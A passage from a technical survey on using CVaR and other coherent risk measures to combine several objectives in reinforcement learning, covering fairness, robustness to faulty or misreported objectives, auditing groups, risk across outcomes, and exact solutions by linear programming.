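The exact switching points come from comparing the CVaRs as functions of $m = 5\alpha$. For $m$ of at least 1, the CVaR of A is $10 - 10/m$ and that of B is $6 - 1/m$. The CVaR of C is $8 - 4/m$ up to $m = 3$ and $9 - 7/m$ after that. B and C are equal at $m = 1.5$, and C and A at $m = 3$. So B has the highest CVaR for tail shares below 0.3, C between 0.3 and 0.6, and A above 0.6.

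In a move from B to C, the fifth stakeholder loses 1 point and the others gain 2 or 3 points each. At a tail share of 0.3, CVaR counts the loss in full and half of one 2-point gain, so they cancel. In a move from C to A, the fifth stakeholder loses 4 points, the third and fourth gain 2 points each, and the first two gain 1 point each. At a tail share of 0.6, the tail includes three stakeholders, and the two 2-point gains offset the 4-point loss. Above 0.6, the 1-point gains also begin to count.

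The policies' ratings change smoothly with the tail share, but the chosen policy can change abruptly. When the tail share rises from 0.59 to 0.61, the choice switches to a different policy and the fifth stakeholder's score falls from 4 to 0. A designer who picked a tail share near 0.6 without a precise reason would benefit from computing the chosen policy over a range of tail shares.

The person who trains a system may also be the wrong person to choose the CVaR level. *Domain Generalisation via Imprecise Learning* gives the example of an engineer who trains a medical model on data from European hospitals without knowing where doctors will use it. It proposes a model that takes the CVaR level as an extra input, so that the doctor can set it later. One test, on bike rental data split by season and year into eight parts, compared each model with the best achievable result at every CVaR level.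 The largest shortfall was 0.42 for the adjustable model, 0.66 for one trained on the worst case and 4.81 for one trained on the average, which fell furthest short when the user wanted something more cautious.

### What a given tail share tolerates

The weight cap also gives limits that hold for any set of policies. Suppose all scores lie between 0 and 1 and the designer requires a CVaR of at least $c$. If $z$ objectives score 0, CVaR is highest when all the others score 1, and it then equals $1 - z/(\alpha n)$, or 0 if the zeros fill the tail. For any positive $c$, therefore,

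$$z \le (1 - c)\,\alpha n.$$

With $n = 100$ objectives and a required CVaR of $c = 0.8$, up to 20 objectives can score 0 under the mean, 2 at a tail share of $\alpha = 0.1$, and none under the minimum. An objective can score 0 only if the tail share is at least 0.05. By the same reasoning, at most $(1-c)\alpha n/(1-s)$ objectives can score $s$ or less, for any $s$ below $c$. At a tail share of 0.1, up to 4 objectives can score 0.5 or less.

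These limits hold only if the policy reaches the required CVaR. If a learner simply maximises CVaR, the best available value may be 0.5, in which case 5 objectives can score 0 at a tail share of 0.1.

Another limit connects CVaR to the standard deviation $\sigma$ of the scores:

$$\bar{x} - \mathrm{CVaR}_\alpha(x) \le \sigma\sqrt{\frac{1-\alpha}{\alpha}}.$$

To prove the bound, let $w$ be the least favourable weighting. The gap on the left is $-\sum (w_i - 1/n)(x_i - \bar{x})$. By the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality, this is at most $\sigma\sqrt{n}$ times the length of the vector with entries $w_i - 1/n$, whose squared length is $\sum w_i^2 - 1/n$. Since no weight exceeds $1/(\alpha n)$ and the weights sum to 1, $\sum w_i^2$ is at most $1/(\alpha n)$. Substituting this gives the bound.

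Policy A has a mean of 8 and a standard deviation of 4. At a tail share of $\alpha = 0.2$, the square root $\sqrt{(1-\alpha)/\alpha}$ is 2, so CVaR can be at most 8 points below the mean. CVaR is 0, so the gap equals this bound. At $\alpha = 0.6$, the bound is 3.27 and the gap is only 1.33. The gap equals the bound when a share $\alpha$ of the objectives has one low score and the rest have one high score. *Extremal cases of distortion risk measures with partial information* (2024) gives these scores as $\mu - \sigma\sqrt{(1-\alpha)/\alpha}$ and $\mu + \sigma\sqrt{\alpha/(1-\alpha)}$, where $\mu$ is the mean and $\sigma$ is the standard deviation. For policy A at $\alpha = 0.2$, they are 0 and 10.

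At a tail share of α, the CVaR of a policy's scores is below their mean by at most √((1 − α)/α) times their standard deviation, which measures how much the objectives disagree. This factor is 1 at a tail share of 0.5, 3 at 0.1 and almost 10 at 0.01. Suppose one policy gets the same score from every objective and another has a higher mean but a standard deviation of 0.1. At a tail share of 0.1, the second policy is certain to have the higher CVaR if its mean is more than 0.3 higher. With a smaller lead, the result depends on how its scores are distributed.

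*Closed-form solutions for worst-case law invariant risk measures* (Li, 2016) extends this result to all operators that give more weight to lower ranks. For rank weights $w_1, \dots, w_n$, the factor becomes $\sqrt{n\sum w_k^2 - 1}$. For three people, the Gini weights 5/9, 3/9 and 1/9 give a factor of 0.54, so they tolerate more disagreement than CVaR at a tail share of two thirds (0.71) or the minimum (1.41).

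The weight cap also limits the effect of mistakes. If one score is wrong by $d$, every allowed weighted average changes by at most $d$ times the cap. The lowest of them, which is CVaR, therefore changes by at most

$$\frac{d}{\alpha n},$$

or by at most $d$ if the cap is 1. At a tail share of 0.4, policy A has a CVaR of 5. If someone records the fifth stakeholder's 0 as 10, CVaR rises to 10, which is the full change the bound allows for an error of 10 with a cap of one half.

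CVaR limits the effect of a large upward error in a score, but it limits the effect of a downward error only if the designer restricts the range of scores. Recording that 0 as 1,000 would also give a CVaR of 10, because the false score would leave the tail. The error would hide one badly served person but have no further effect. Recording the 0 as −1,000 would lower CVaR by 500, and a more negative score would lower it further.

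### Protecting a minority and resisting a faulty objective

The extra weight on low scores that protects one badly served person can also go to an objective that is wrong. Suppose 99 of 100 objectives give policy P a score of 0.8 and the last one gives it 0. Policy Q gets a 1 from the last objective and the same score $s$ from each of the others. The table shows how low $s$ can be with Q still winning.

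| Tail share | Weight cap | Q wins if $s$ is above |
|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 1 | 0 |
| 0.02 | 0.5 | 0.40 |
| 0.1 | 0.1 | 0.72 |
| 0.5 | 0.02 | 0.78 |
| 1 | 0.01 | 0.79 |

If the last objective represents a person whom policy P would harm, the table shows how much the other objectives can lose to protect that person. At a tail share of 0.1, each loses at most 0.08 to raise the person's score from 0 to 1. Under the minimum, each can lose almost everything. If the last objective is instead a broken reward model or a false report, one bad input can cause these same losses. The scores are identical in the two cases, so no tail share can both protect the person and resist the bad input.

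A group of $g$ objectives can receive a share $g/(\alpha n)$ of the weight, and can receive all of it once $g$ reaches $\alpha n$. A tail share of 0.1 therefore gives all the weight to the worst-served tenth of the objectives, whether they represent a real minority or people colluding to misreport their preferences. If 2% of the objectives are corrupt, they can receive up to a fifth of the weight at that tail share. For CVaR to work well, the groups that need protection should be considerably larger than the likely number of faulty objectives.

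In *DORO*, Zhai, Dan and colleagues (2021) show how much this can matter in practice, although they apply CVaR to individual training examples rather than whole objectives. They trained a small neural network to predict reoffending from 5,049 records, using either the average loss, CVaR, or a related method that also gives hard examples more weight. Both cautious methods had lower test accuracy than averaging, even for the worst-off of four demographic groups, and their accuracy fluctuated during training. After the researchers removed the 1,000 records that an ordinary model fitted worst, both methods became accurate and stable. When they then flipped 20% of the remaining labels, averaging got slightly worse and the cautious methods got much worse.

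This is good evidence that CVaR is sensitive to bad data, but it doesn't show that all the removed records were bad. Some may have been correct records of unusual people, and a designer might choose CVaR to protect those people. *Contextures* (2025), which discusses the same experiment, accepts that not all of the removed records were outliers.

Zhai and colleagues propose ignoring a small share of the highest losses and applying CVaR to the rest. They report better and more stable results on three large datasets. For objectives, this would mean discarding the lowest scores before averaging the next lowest. In the five-stakeholder example, discarding the lowest score leaves A with four 10s, so A wins at every tail share and the fifth stakeholder gets 0. Trimming makes sense when the lowest scores are probably errors, but it is a bad idea when they represent people.

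A low cap on each objective's weight may not be enough if its scores can be any size. Kleine Buening, Gan and colleagues (2025) study $k$ people who compare pairs of outcomes, and who may lie to get a policy they prefer, in *Strategyproof Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*. They prove that a single liar can make the learned policy almost arbitrarily bad, even under a method that maximises average welfare. In their example, the liar exaggerates a preference about a feature that nobody really cares about. Each person has a weight of only $1/k$, so the harm must come from the exaggeration. Limiting each objective's range of scores is therefore as important as limiting its weight.

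They also prove that any method under which nobody ever gains by lying achieves, in the worst case, at most $1/k$ of the best possible average welfare. As a compromise, they take the median of the reward functions learned from the different people, which makes lying nearly pointless under some extra assumptions. But a median resists extreme reports by giving them little influence, and an honest minority's reports may also be extreme. CVaR lets extreme reports have influence but limits it with the cap. Hu and colleagues apply this approach to training and report that it is robust against adversarial participants.

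### Improvements outside the tail

CVaR with a tail share below 1 can stay the same after a Pareto improvement. Suppose a change to policy B raises the first stakeholder's score from 6 to 9 and leaves the other scores unchanged. At a tail share of 0.4, CVaR averages the two lowest scores, which are 5 and 6 both before and after the change, so it stays at 5.5. Maximising CVaR therefore gives a learner no incentive to make the change, even though it would leave no stakeholder worse off.

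A policy with the highest possible CVaR still meets the weaker standard that Hu and colleagues call *weak* Pareto optimality, meaning that no other policy raises every score at once. If one did, and the smallest rise was $\delta$, CVaR would rise by at least $\delta$. Any improvement the policy misses must therefore leave at least one score unchanged.

Mixing in some of the mean repairs this. For a share $\beta$ between 0 and 1, let

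$$\rho(x) = (1-\beta)\,\mathrm{CVaR}_\alpha(x) + \beta\,\bar{x}.$$

A Pareto improvement that adds $G$ points in total never lowers the CVaR and raises the mean by $G/n$, so $\rho$ rises by at least $\beta G/n$. With $\beta = 0.1$, the change to policy B raises $\rho$ by 0.06. Any policy that maximises $\rho$ is therefore Pareto-optimal. The mixture is still coherent, and every objective now has a weight of at least $\beta/n$.

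The same mixture appears in finance. The investor in *Robust Optimal Portfolio in a Mixture Setting with Partial Ambiguity* (2026) minimises the expected loss plus a chosen multiple of its CVaR. A multiple of 9 gives the same ranking as $\beta = 0.1$.

A small share $\beta$ of the mean is usually enough to break ties without changing much else. With the minimum as the CVaR part, policy B remains the best of the three until $\beta$ reaches about 0.36, then C is best up to about 0.91, and A after that. The largest weight on one objective changes only slightly, to $(1-\beta)/(\alpha n) + \beta/n$. With 100 objectives, a tail share of 0.1 and $\beta = 0.1$, it falls from 0.1 to 0.091, so protection for minorities and resistance to faulty objectives stay about the same. There is little reason to use pure CVaR when all the objectives are believed to be genuine, but if some are corrupt, the mean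 part will slightly reward the learner for scoring well on them.

### Why a worst case needs more data

A designer rarely knows the scores exactly. Suppose a policy has a true score of 0.8 on each of 100 objectives, and each estimate has an independent, normally distributed error with a standard deviation of 0.1. The lowest estimate will be about 0.55 on average, even though the policy serves no objective badly. The ten lowest will average about 0.63, and the mean of all 100 will be close to 0.8. The smaller the tail share, the more CVaR reflects estimates that happen to be too low.

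*Multi-Group Fairness Evaluation via Conditional Value-at-Risk Testing* (Monteiro Paes, Suresh and colleagues, 2023) works out how much less data an auditor needs when CVaR replaces the worst case. The auditor wants to know whether a classifier treats many groups alike. Each group is a combination of attributes such as sex, race and age, so ten yes-or-no attributes make 1,024 groups. A group's gap is the absolute difference between its rate of, say, favourable decisions and the average rate over the groups, so a group treated unusually well also has a gap.

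Suppose first that the auditor must tell a classifier with no gaps from one whose largest gap is at least $\varepsilon$. The researchers prove that with $G$ equally common groups, this takes on the order of $G/\varepsilon^2$ randomly drawn cases, because only one case in $G$ comes from any given group, and it takes about $1/\varepsilon^2$ cases from a group to distinguish its rate from the average.

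If the auditor instead tests whether the CVaR of the gaps is zero or at least $\varepsilon$, the number of cases needed grows only with $\sqrt{G}$, for a fixed tail share and threshold. The test estimates the variance of the rates across groups, which must be at least $\alpha\varepsilon^2$ if the CVaR of the gaps is $\varepsilon$, but it does not identify which groups have the gaps. Estimating this variance requires pairs of cases from the same group. $N$ random cases contain about $N^2/(2G)$ such pairs, so they become common once $N$ passes $\sqrt{G}$. With a single bad group, $\alpha$ is in effect $1/G$, and the variance may be as small as about $\varepsilon^2/G$, which is very hard to detect.

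If the auditor can choose which groups to sample, the number of cases need not depend on $G$, provided no group is too large. The auditor picks a limited number of groups at random and draws several cases from each. If the gaps affect a substantial share of the groups, some of the chosen groups will probably show them, but the auditor would probably miss a single bad group.

For 50,000 cases and a threshold of 0.1, Monteiro Paes and colleagues calculate a limit of about $2^{17.6}$ groups for the worst case, or 17 yes-or-no attributes. For CVaR with a tail share of 0.1 (a level of 0.9 in their notation), the limit is about $2^{25.2}$ groups, or 25 attributes. These figures have limited practical use because they allow the test to be wrong 45% of the time and come from proofs that no test can work beyond the limit. The proofs do not guarantee that a test will work below it.

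The researchers also simulated 1,024 groups, with a favourable rate of 5% in a fifth of them and 50% in the rest. They scored each test by the area under its curve of false positives against false negatives, where 0 is perfect and 0.5 is guessing. The worst-case test stayed above 0.3 at every sample size they tried, while the CVaR tests were below 0.2 with 300 cases. The simulation suits CVaR because about 200 groups were treated badly. In a run with 512 cases and equally common groups, the CVaR test did no better than the worst-case test when cases were drawn at random. It had a clear advantage only when the researchers chose which groups to sample.

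Testing whether the CVaR of the gaps is large takes less data than testing whether the largest gap is large, because it is an easier problem. The largest gap is always at least as large as the CVaR, but it can be large even when the CVaR is small. Suppose there are 1,000 equally weighted groups, and one has a rate 0.5 below the rate that all the others share. At a tail share of 0.1, the CVaR of the gaps is less than 0.006, so a test with a threshold of 0.1 is not designed to detect that group's gap. The researchers acknowledge that CVaR may overlook rare groups. If a very small group is very important, the auditor has to collect data on that group specifically.

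The tail share also matters when the objectives are a sample, such as reward functions learned from a few hundred of a company's users. For losses between 0 and 1, Curi and colleagues bound the expected error of CVaR computed from $N$ samples by a quantity proportional to $1/(\alpha\sqrt{N})$. Reducing the tail share $\alpha$ from 0.2 to 0.1 doubles the bound, and offsetting this takes four times as many samples.

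Small groups also cause problems in real data. *Fairness in multi-class multi-group classification problems via contextial coherent risk measures* tests classifiers on public health coverage data from eight American states, with ten groups formed from sex and race. Two existing fairness methods left the groups' true positive rates more unequal than a plain classifier did. The suggested reason is that they constrained ten rates at once, several of them estimated from very few positive examples, and fitted the noise. The paper's own method, based on a coherent risk measure, gave the most equal rates in every state.

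One remedy for noisy estimates in small groups is to pull them towards the overall average, which *MESD* (2026) does before it applies CVaR to differences between groups. This can hide a real difference. *Statistical and Structural Approaches to Algorithmic Fairness* (2026) warns that small groups may provide too little statistical evidence for a firm conclusion even when disparities are large. *Intersectional Fairness via Mixed-Integer Optimization* (2026) describes a more extreme failure in an earlier measure that used a prior assumption to steady its estimates. With many attributes, the assumption determined the result almost regardless of the data.

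## Risk across objectives and risk across outcomes

A policy's score under an objective is an expected return, so it already averages over random outcomes. An operator applied to the scores is therefore sensitive to differences between objectives, but not to how much the return varies by chance under each one. Most work on risk in reinforcement learning instead applies CVaR to the returns under a single reward function, averaging the lowest returns that can occur by chance.

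Let $G_i$ be the return under objective $i$ on one run, so that $J_i = \mathbb{E}[G_i]$. Suppose a policy gives two people 10 points each in nine runs out of ten and 0 each in the tenth. The scores $J_1$ and $J_2$ are both 9, so CVaR across objectives is 9 at every tail share. For either person alone, CVaR across outcomes with a tail share of 0.1 is 0. Another policy gives the first person 10 and the second person 0 on every run. This policy has no risk across outcomes, but its lowest score is 0.

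### One reward function, many outcomes

*Risk-Averse Fine-tuning of Large Language Models* (Chaudhary, Dinesha and colleagues, 2025) uses CVaR across outcomes to make language models respond better to hostile prompts. Ordinary fine-tuning raises the average reward, so many pleasant replies can make up for a few toxic ones. Here, the model completes a batch of prompts, one fixed reward model scores the completions, and only the lowest-scoring ones contribute to the update. Training starts with the full batch and gradually narrows the selection, because using only the worst completions early on would leave the model too few successes to learn from.

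In one test, the small language model GPT-2 continued film reviews and was rewarded for positive sentiment. On the most negative openings, its average score was −1.16 after ordinary fine-tuning and −0.44 after risk-averse fine-tuning. Each figure comes from three training runs, with standard deviations of 0.37 and 0.51, so the size of the gain is uncertain. GPT-J, which is about fifty times larger, scored −1.51 and −1.11 in a single run of each method. Toxicity also fell on two other datasets. However, the models became slightly worse at predicting a fixed sample of positive text.

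Liu, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Risk-Conditioned Fine-Tuning of Large Language Models*, made the tail share an input to the model, so a user can change it after training. Their method uses the Rockafellar–Uryasev formula, and a small extra network predicts the reference level $\eta$ for each prompt and tail share. They trained at five tail shares from 0.1 to 0.9 and tested at four values in between. The table gives the CVaR of a 70-million-parameter model's harmlessness scores at two of the test values.

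| Model | CVaR at tail share 0.2 | CVaR at tail share 0.8 |
|---|---|---|
| Adjustable | 8.54 | 9.19 |
| Trained for the tail share in the test | 8.58 | 9.21 |
| Trained for 0.1 only | 8.48 | 9.14 |
| Trained for 0.9 only | 5.57 | 8.74 |

The adjustable model nearly matches the specially trained ones, but so does the model trained only for a tail share of 0.1, and the differences are smaller than the standard deviations of about 0.2. Caution barely lowered performance on this benchmark, so adjusting it could bring little benefit. On film reviews, the model trained for 0.1 fell behind at a tail share of 0.8, scoring 0.79 against the adjustable model's 0.90, though the results there varied more between runs.

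The two methods also apply CVaR to different sets of outcomes. Chaudhary and colleagues' algorithm selects the worst completions from the whole batch, whatever the prompt. Liu and colleagues compute CVaR separately for each prompt and then average over prompts. They describe Chaudhary and colleagues' method as doing the same, but its algorithm pools the prompts. Suppose one prompt always gets a reply with a reward of 9 and another, equally common, always gets a reply with a reward of 1. With a tail share of one half, the pooled CVaR is 1, while the average of the separate CVaRs is 5, the same as the mean.

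If different groups of users send the two prompts, pooling gives some priority to the badly served group and the separate calculation gives none. CVaR across outcomes can therefore protect people when the user's identity is treated as random, but it can't protect an interest that the single reward model leaves out.

### Averaging before or after merging

With several objectives and an element of chance, a designer must decide whether to average over outcomes before or after merging the objectives:

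$$\rho\big(\mathbb{E}[G_1], \dots, \mathbb{E}[G_n]\big) \qquad \text{or} \qquad \mathbb{E}\big[\rho(G_1, \dots, G_n)\big].$$

Averaging over outcomes before merging the objectives is usually called *scalarised expected returns*, and merging before averaging is called *expected scalarised returns*, as in *It's a matter of timescale* (2026).

Suppose a fair coin decides which of two people receives 1 point, so the outcome is either (1, 0) or (0, 1). Each person's expected return is 0.5, so the minimum of the expected returns is 0.5. Someone receives 0 on every toss, so the expected minimum is 0. With the mean in place of the minimum, both calculations give 0.5.

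For a coherent operator, merging first can never give the higher value. Take any weighting $w$ in the weight set of $\rho$. On every run, the weighted average of the returns is at least $\rho(G_1, \dots, G_n)$, so

$$\sum_{i=1}^n w_i\,\mathbb{E}[G_i] = \mathbb{E}\left[\sum_{i=1}^n w_i G_i\right] \ge \mathbb{E}\big[\rho(G_1, \dots, G_n)\big].$$

This holds for every allowed weighting, including the least favourable one, which gives $\rho$ of the expected returns.

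Fan, Peng and colleagues (2022), in *Welfare and Fairness in Multi-objective Reinforcement Learning*, compare the coin with a policy that always gives both people slightly less than 0.5. They use the geometric mean, which, like the minimum, is 0 whenever one person gets nothing. The coin scores higher if each person's reward is averaged over episodes before the two are merged, but the steady policy scores higher if the rewards are merged within each episode and then averaged. They merge first, because otherwise a policy could count as fair while being unfair in every episode.

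*Inference-Time Policy Alignment for Fair Reinforcement Learning* (2026) takes the opposite view, that only averaging first can guarantee fair treatment. In an invented example of how merging first can go wrong, the alternative to the coin always gives the first person 0.9 and the second 0.3. Its expected minimum is 0.3, so it beats the coin. Over a hundred episodes, the first person would collect 90 points and the second 30, while the coin would give each about 50.

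Both arguments are sound, but they apply to different situations. Peng, Tian and Fain (2025), in *Multi-objective Reinforcement Learning with Nonlinear Preferences*, accept that averaging first makes sense for repeated decisions but point out that it guarantees nothing about any particular run. Repetition helps only if the same people come back, because if every episode involves a new pair, the person who loses the toss doesn't get another chance.

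Merging the reward functions before averaging over outcomes is often right when they are separate criteria. A drug molecule that must pass two tests is useless if it passes only one, even if a coin toss decided which. Averaging first fits better when the reward functions are rival guesses about one goal. The true reward function does not depend on the coin toss, so the policy of tossing the coin has an expected return of 0.5 whichever guess is correct. The expected minimum would treat the policy as if the toss always went against the correct guess.

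Merging first also makes the learner's problem harder, because past rewards affect which action is best. Peng and colleagues give an example in which the learner maximizes the product of two returns. Future returns of (1, 1) are better than (10, 0) when the learner starts from zero, since the products are 1 and 0. But if the learner has already collected (0, 10), the totals would be (1, 11) and (10, 10), with products of 11 and 100, so the second option is better. The learner therefore must track its running totals.

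Fan and colleagues prove that, assuming P ≠ NP, no efficient algorithm can get arbitrarily close to the best expected geometric mean in general, even in an environment without chance. Their proof turns the division of indivisible goods into a learning problem in which each step presents one item and the action determines who gets it. Averaging over outcomes before taking the geometric mean avoids this difficulty because a randomised policy can in effect split an item.

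A further problem arises when information arrives gradually. In *Fair Prophets* (2026), a policy irrevocably divides a limited budget among agents whose values are revealed one at a time. If the policy merges the agents' rewards first, it must balance the agents on every realised sequence, so the result depends heavily on how much budget remains when later values appear.

### Fairness before and after the draw

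Economists debated the same choice long before machine learning researchers did. The coin example goes back to Diamond (1967), in *Cardinal Welfare, Individualistic Ethics, and Interpersonal Comparison of Utility*, a reply to Harsanyi's argument that social welfare is a weighted sum of individual utilities. In the version given by Epstein and Segal (1992), in *Quadratic Social Welfare Functions*, a government has one indivisible good and two identical citizens, A and B. It can give the good to A outright or toss a coin. Many people think the coin is better because it gives both a fair chance.

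Averaging first agrees with them if the operator is the minimum, since the coin then scores 0.5 and the outright gift scores 0. The expected minimum is 0 for both. More generally, any rule that scores each final distribution and then takes an expectation must score the coin and the gift equally if it scores (1, 0) and (0, 1) equally. This follows from the *independence axiom* of expected utility theory, under which a lottery between two equally good options is as good as either one.

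Epstein and Segal replace this axiom with weaker ones, including a strict preference for randomising. If society is indifferent between two options, but at least one person prefers the first and at least one prefers the second, a fair coin toss between them must be better than either. Coherent operators on expected scores guarantee only that the toss is no worse. For example, suppose three people score (0, 1, 2) under one option and (0, 2, 1) under the other. The toss gives them expected scores of (0, 1.5, 1.5). The minimum is still 0, so it ranks the toss equal to either option, even though the toss treats the second and third people more equally.

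Assessing fairness before the draw causes a problem if the learner replans afterwards. Once the coin has landed in A's favour, the expected scores from that point on are (1, 0), and tossing again would restore them to (0.5, 0.5). A learner that kept replanning to maximise the minimum of the expected scores would therefore toss again every time. To avoid this, it has to commit to the result of the first toss.

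Fleurbaey (2006), in *Assessing risky social decisions*, defends judging outcomes after the draw and proposes the expected value of the *equal-equivalent* as the criterion. The equal-equivalent is the level that would be just as good as the actual distribution if everyone had it. For a coherent operator, this level is $\rho(x)$, since giving everyone $\rho(x)$ produces the same rating as $x$. The expected value of a coherent operator is therefore a criterion of Fleurbaey's kind. Fleurbaey also considers how this approach could include a concern for fair chances. One way is to count having had a fair chance as part of what a person receives, so that losing a fair draw is better than being passed over.

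### Nested risk measures

A designer may care about bad luck and unequal treatment at the same time. Expected scores hide the bad luck, but an operator can replace each expectation with a more cautious measure before it combines the objectives:

$$\rho_{\text{nested}} = \rho_0\big(\rho_1(G_1), \dots, \rho_n(G_n)\big).$$

The inner measures $\rho_1, \dots, \rho_n$ each account for risk across outcomes in one objective, while the outer operator $\rho_0$ accounts for differences between the objectives. If every inner measure is the expectation, the composition is just $\rho_0$ applied to the score vector.

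*Fair Risk Optimization of Distributed Systems* develops this construction for systems of separate units, such as areas that share relief supplies after a disaster. Each unit can calculate its own risk and report a single number without revealing confidential data. The alternative, combining the units' losses in each outcome and then measuring the risk of the result, requires access to every unit's data.

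If the inner and outer measures are all coherent, so is the nested measure. It inherits monotonicity and the shift and scaling properties directly, because both layers have them. The nested measure is also concave. Each inner measure gives a mixture of two sets of returns a value at least as high as the same weighted average of its values for the two sets. The outer measure preserves these inequalities because it is monotone, and concavity of the nested measure then follows from the outer measure's own concavity. This proof fails if the outer measure is not monotone, as with the mean minus the variance.

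The table compares two simple orders with a nested measure that first takes CVaR at a tail share of 0.75 and then takes the minimum of the results.

| Policy for two people | Minimum of expected returns | Expected minimum | CVaR for each person, then minimum |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always (1, 0) | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Coin between (1, 0) and (0, 1) | 0.5 | 0 | 0.33 |
| Coin between (1, 1) and (0, 0) | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.33 |
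| Always (0.4, 0.4) | 0.4 | 0.4 | 0.4 |

The nested measure rates a certain 0.4 for each person above either coin. It gives the two coins the same rating because each person faces the same gamble in both. It therefore cannot distinguish a policy under which one person loses from a policy under which everyone may lose together. If shared disasters are especially bad, the designer needs a measure applied to the objectives jointly.

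The tail shares for objectives and outcomes also multiply. If each is 0.1, the measure covers only the worst tenth of outcomes for the worst-served tenth of objectives, which is one hundredth of all combinations. Estimates from a small number of runs will therefore be very noisy.

*Fairness in Multi-Class Multi-Group Classification Problems via Contextual Coherent Risk Measures* (Dentcheva and Tian, 2026) uses the same structure to train classifiers. The inner measure covers the errors within each component, such as a group, and the outer operator is either a mean-semideviation or a mixture of the mean and CVaR. The paper also rewrites the semideviation penalty as a sum of pairwise gaps, but the two can differ. For three equally weighted groups with risks of 0, 1 and 2, the semideviation is 1/3 and the sum of gaps is 4/9. Both penalties give coherent operators, but anyone implementing the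 method has to choose between them.

### Why a fixed weighting can have the same optimum

Choosing between two policies with a weighted coin can achieve any point on the line segment between their score vectors, so the set of attainable score vectors is convex. The learner doesn't need to remember the toss, because a policy that randomises at each step can reach the same scores, as the next section shows using occupancy measures.

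Peng and colleagues give the example of a taxi that has time for three rides in neighbourhood A, one in each neighbourhood, or two in neighbourhood B. The score vectors are (3, 0), (1, 1) and (0, 2). The option (1, 1) has the highest minimum but never the highest weighted average. With weights of $w$ on A and $1-w$ on B, it is always worth 1, while the other two are worth $3w$ and $2(1-w)$, and at least one of these is always 1.2 or more.

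If the taxi can randomise, it can serve only A with probability 0.4 and only B with probability 0.6. The expected scores are then (1.2, 1.2), which is better than (1, 1) for both neighbourhoods. This mixture is also optimal for a fixed weighting. With weights of 0.4 on A and 0.6 on B, the mixture, (3, 0) and (0, 2) all have a weighted score of 1.2, while (1, 1) has a weighted score of 1.

The same holds for any coherent operator when the attainable set is convex, closed and bounded. Let $J^*$ be an attainable score vector with the highest rating. All vectors with a higher rating form a convex set, because the operator is concave, and this set does not overlap with the attainable set. A plane therefore separates the two. Its direction gives a weighting under which no attainable vector beats $J^*$, and monotonicity ensures that no weight is negative. This weighting belongs to the operator's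 weight set $W$, and

$$\max_{\pi}\,\min_{w \in W}\,\sum_{i=1}^n w_i J_i(\pi) = \min_{w \in W}\,\max_{\pi}\,\sum_{i=1}^n w_i J_i(\pi).$$

Park, Byeon and colleagues (2024), in *The Max-Min Formulation of Multi-Objective Reinforcement Learning*, prove this equality for the minimum.

A learner that may randomise needs only policies that are optimal for some weighting of the objectives, and mixtures of them, as *A Survey of Multi-Objective Sequential Decision-Making* (2014) notes. *Computing the Exact Pareto Front in Average-Cost Multi-Objective Markov Decision Processes* (2026) shows that, with $K$ objectives, mixing $K$ deterministic policies is enough if the combining rule strictly increases with every Pareto improvement. CVaR and the minimum do not meet this condition on their own, but they do when a small share of the mean is added.

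The right weighting depends on what is attainable. If the taxi could complete three rides in B instead of two, the weights would change from 0.4 and 0.6 to 0.5 each. A designer therefore usually can't specify the weights before solving the problem.

### Why one reward function is still not enough

A designer generally cannot replace the minimum with a single reward function $\sum w_i R_i$, whatever the weights. Skalse and Abate (2024) prove this in *On the Limitations of Markovian Rewards* for *Markovian* reward functions, which depend only on the current state and action. They require the single reward function to rank all policies in the same order as the rule for combining the objectives, which is possible only if the rule ranks policies by a fixed weighted sum of their scores. Maximising the minimum score meets this requirement only if one objective gives every policy a score at least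 as low as the others do, so that the other objectives never affect the minimum.

Under any reward function, the value of an even mixture of two policies is the average of their values, so the mixture cannot rank above both. In the coin example, the minimum is 0.5 for the mixture and 0 for each of the two policies, so no reward function can reproduce the minimum's ranking.

This is consistent with the existence of an optimal fixed weighting. With equal weights, (1, 0), (0, 1) and every mixture of them are worth 0.5, so all of them are optimal, and ordinary training may well settle on (1, 0) instead of the even mixture. Park and colleagues work through the same problem with actions worth (3, 0), (0, 3) and (1, 1) per step. Finding the best weights gives the correct maximin value, but the usual way of reading a policy from the solution always picks one of the first two actions, so one objective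 gets zero reward. They add a small bonus for random behaviour, which breaks the tie and leads to a nearly even mixture.

There is no tie if a third policy scores (0.6, 0.6), because equal weights select it uniquely. It also has the highest minimum. Skalse and Abate still require the correct ranking of all policies because training in complex environments rarely reaches the optimum. Equal weights would rank (1, 0) above (0.4, 0.4), so a learner that stopped short of the best policy could end up with a much lower minimum than necessary.

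Their informal explanation is less convincing than the theorem. They suggest that the best choice of which objective to reward may depend on what each has already received. That is true of the expected minimum, but they define the rule in terms of expected scores. Under that definition, a policy that ignores the past and chooses at random can be just as good as one that remembers it.

Skalse and Abate prove a similar limit for risk across outcomes. If the discount factor is at least 0.5 and two Markovian reward functions rank all paths in the same order, their returns differ only by a positive multiple and a constant. A designer therefore cannot make a learner cautious by finding a reward function whose return is the logarithm of the original return.

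Adding the running totals and the time remaining to the state removes this obstacle. A reward given at the end can then be any function of the totals, including their minimum, so maximising the expected minimum becomes an ordinary learning problem with one reward function, though a larger one. Peng and colleagues keep its size manageable by rounding the totals to a grid. Memory does not help with the minimum of the expected scores, because the coin argument applies to every reward function, including one that depends on the whole path.

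## Training a single policy on a CVaR of several rewards

If a learner may randomise, the policy with the highest CVaR is also optimal for some fixed weighting of the rewards, but that weighting is unknown before training. A training method therefore has to find the weights and the policy together. When the environment is small and fully known, a linear programme can find both exactly. In larger environments the learner has to improve its policy step by step, and methods differ mainly in how they set the weights at each step.

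### An exact solution for small, known environments

Suppose the environment has finitely many states and actions, and the designer knows the probability $P(s' \mid s, a)$ of moving to state $s'$ after action $a$ in state $s$. The *occupancy measure* of a policy counts how often the policy takes each action in each state, discounting later visits in the same way as later rewards:

$$u(s,a) = \mathbb{E}\left[\sum_{t=0}^{\infty}\gamma^t\,\mathbf{1}(s_t = s,\ a_t = a)\right].$$

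If $r_i(s,a)$ is the expected reward under objective $i$ for taking action $a$ in state $s$, the score is $J_i = \sum_{s,a} u(s,a)\, r_i(s,a)$. Scores are linear in the occupancies $u(s,a)$, but they depend on action probabilities in a complicated way, because early actions change which states come later.

The occupancies must be consistent with each other. Discounted visits to a state come either from starting there, with probability $p_0(s)$, or from arriving from another state:

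$$\sum_a u(s,a) = p_0(s) + \gamma\sum_{s',a'} P(s \mid s',a')\,u(s',a') \quad \text{for every } s.$$

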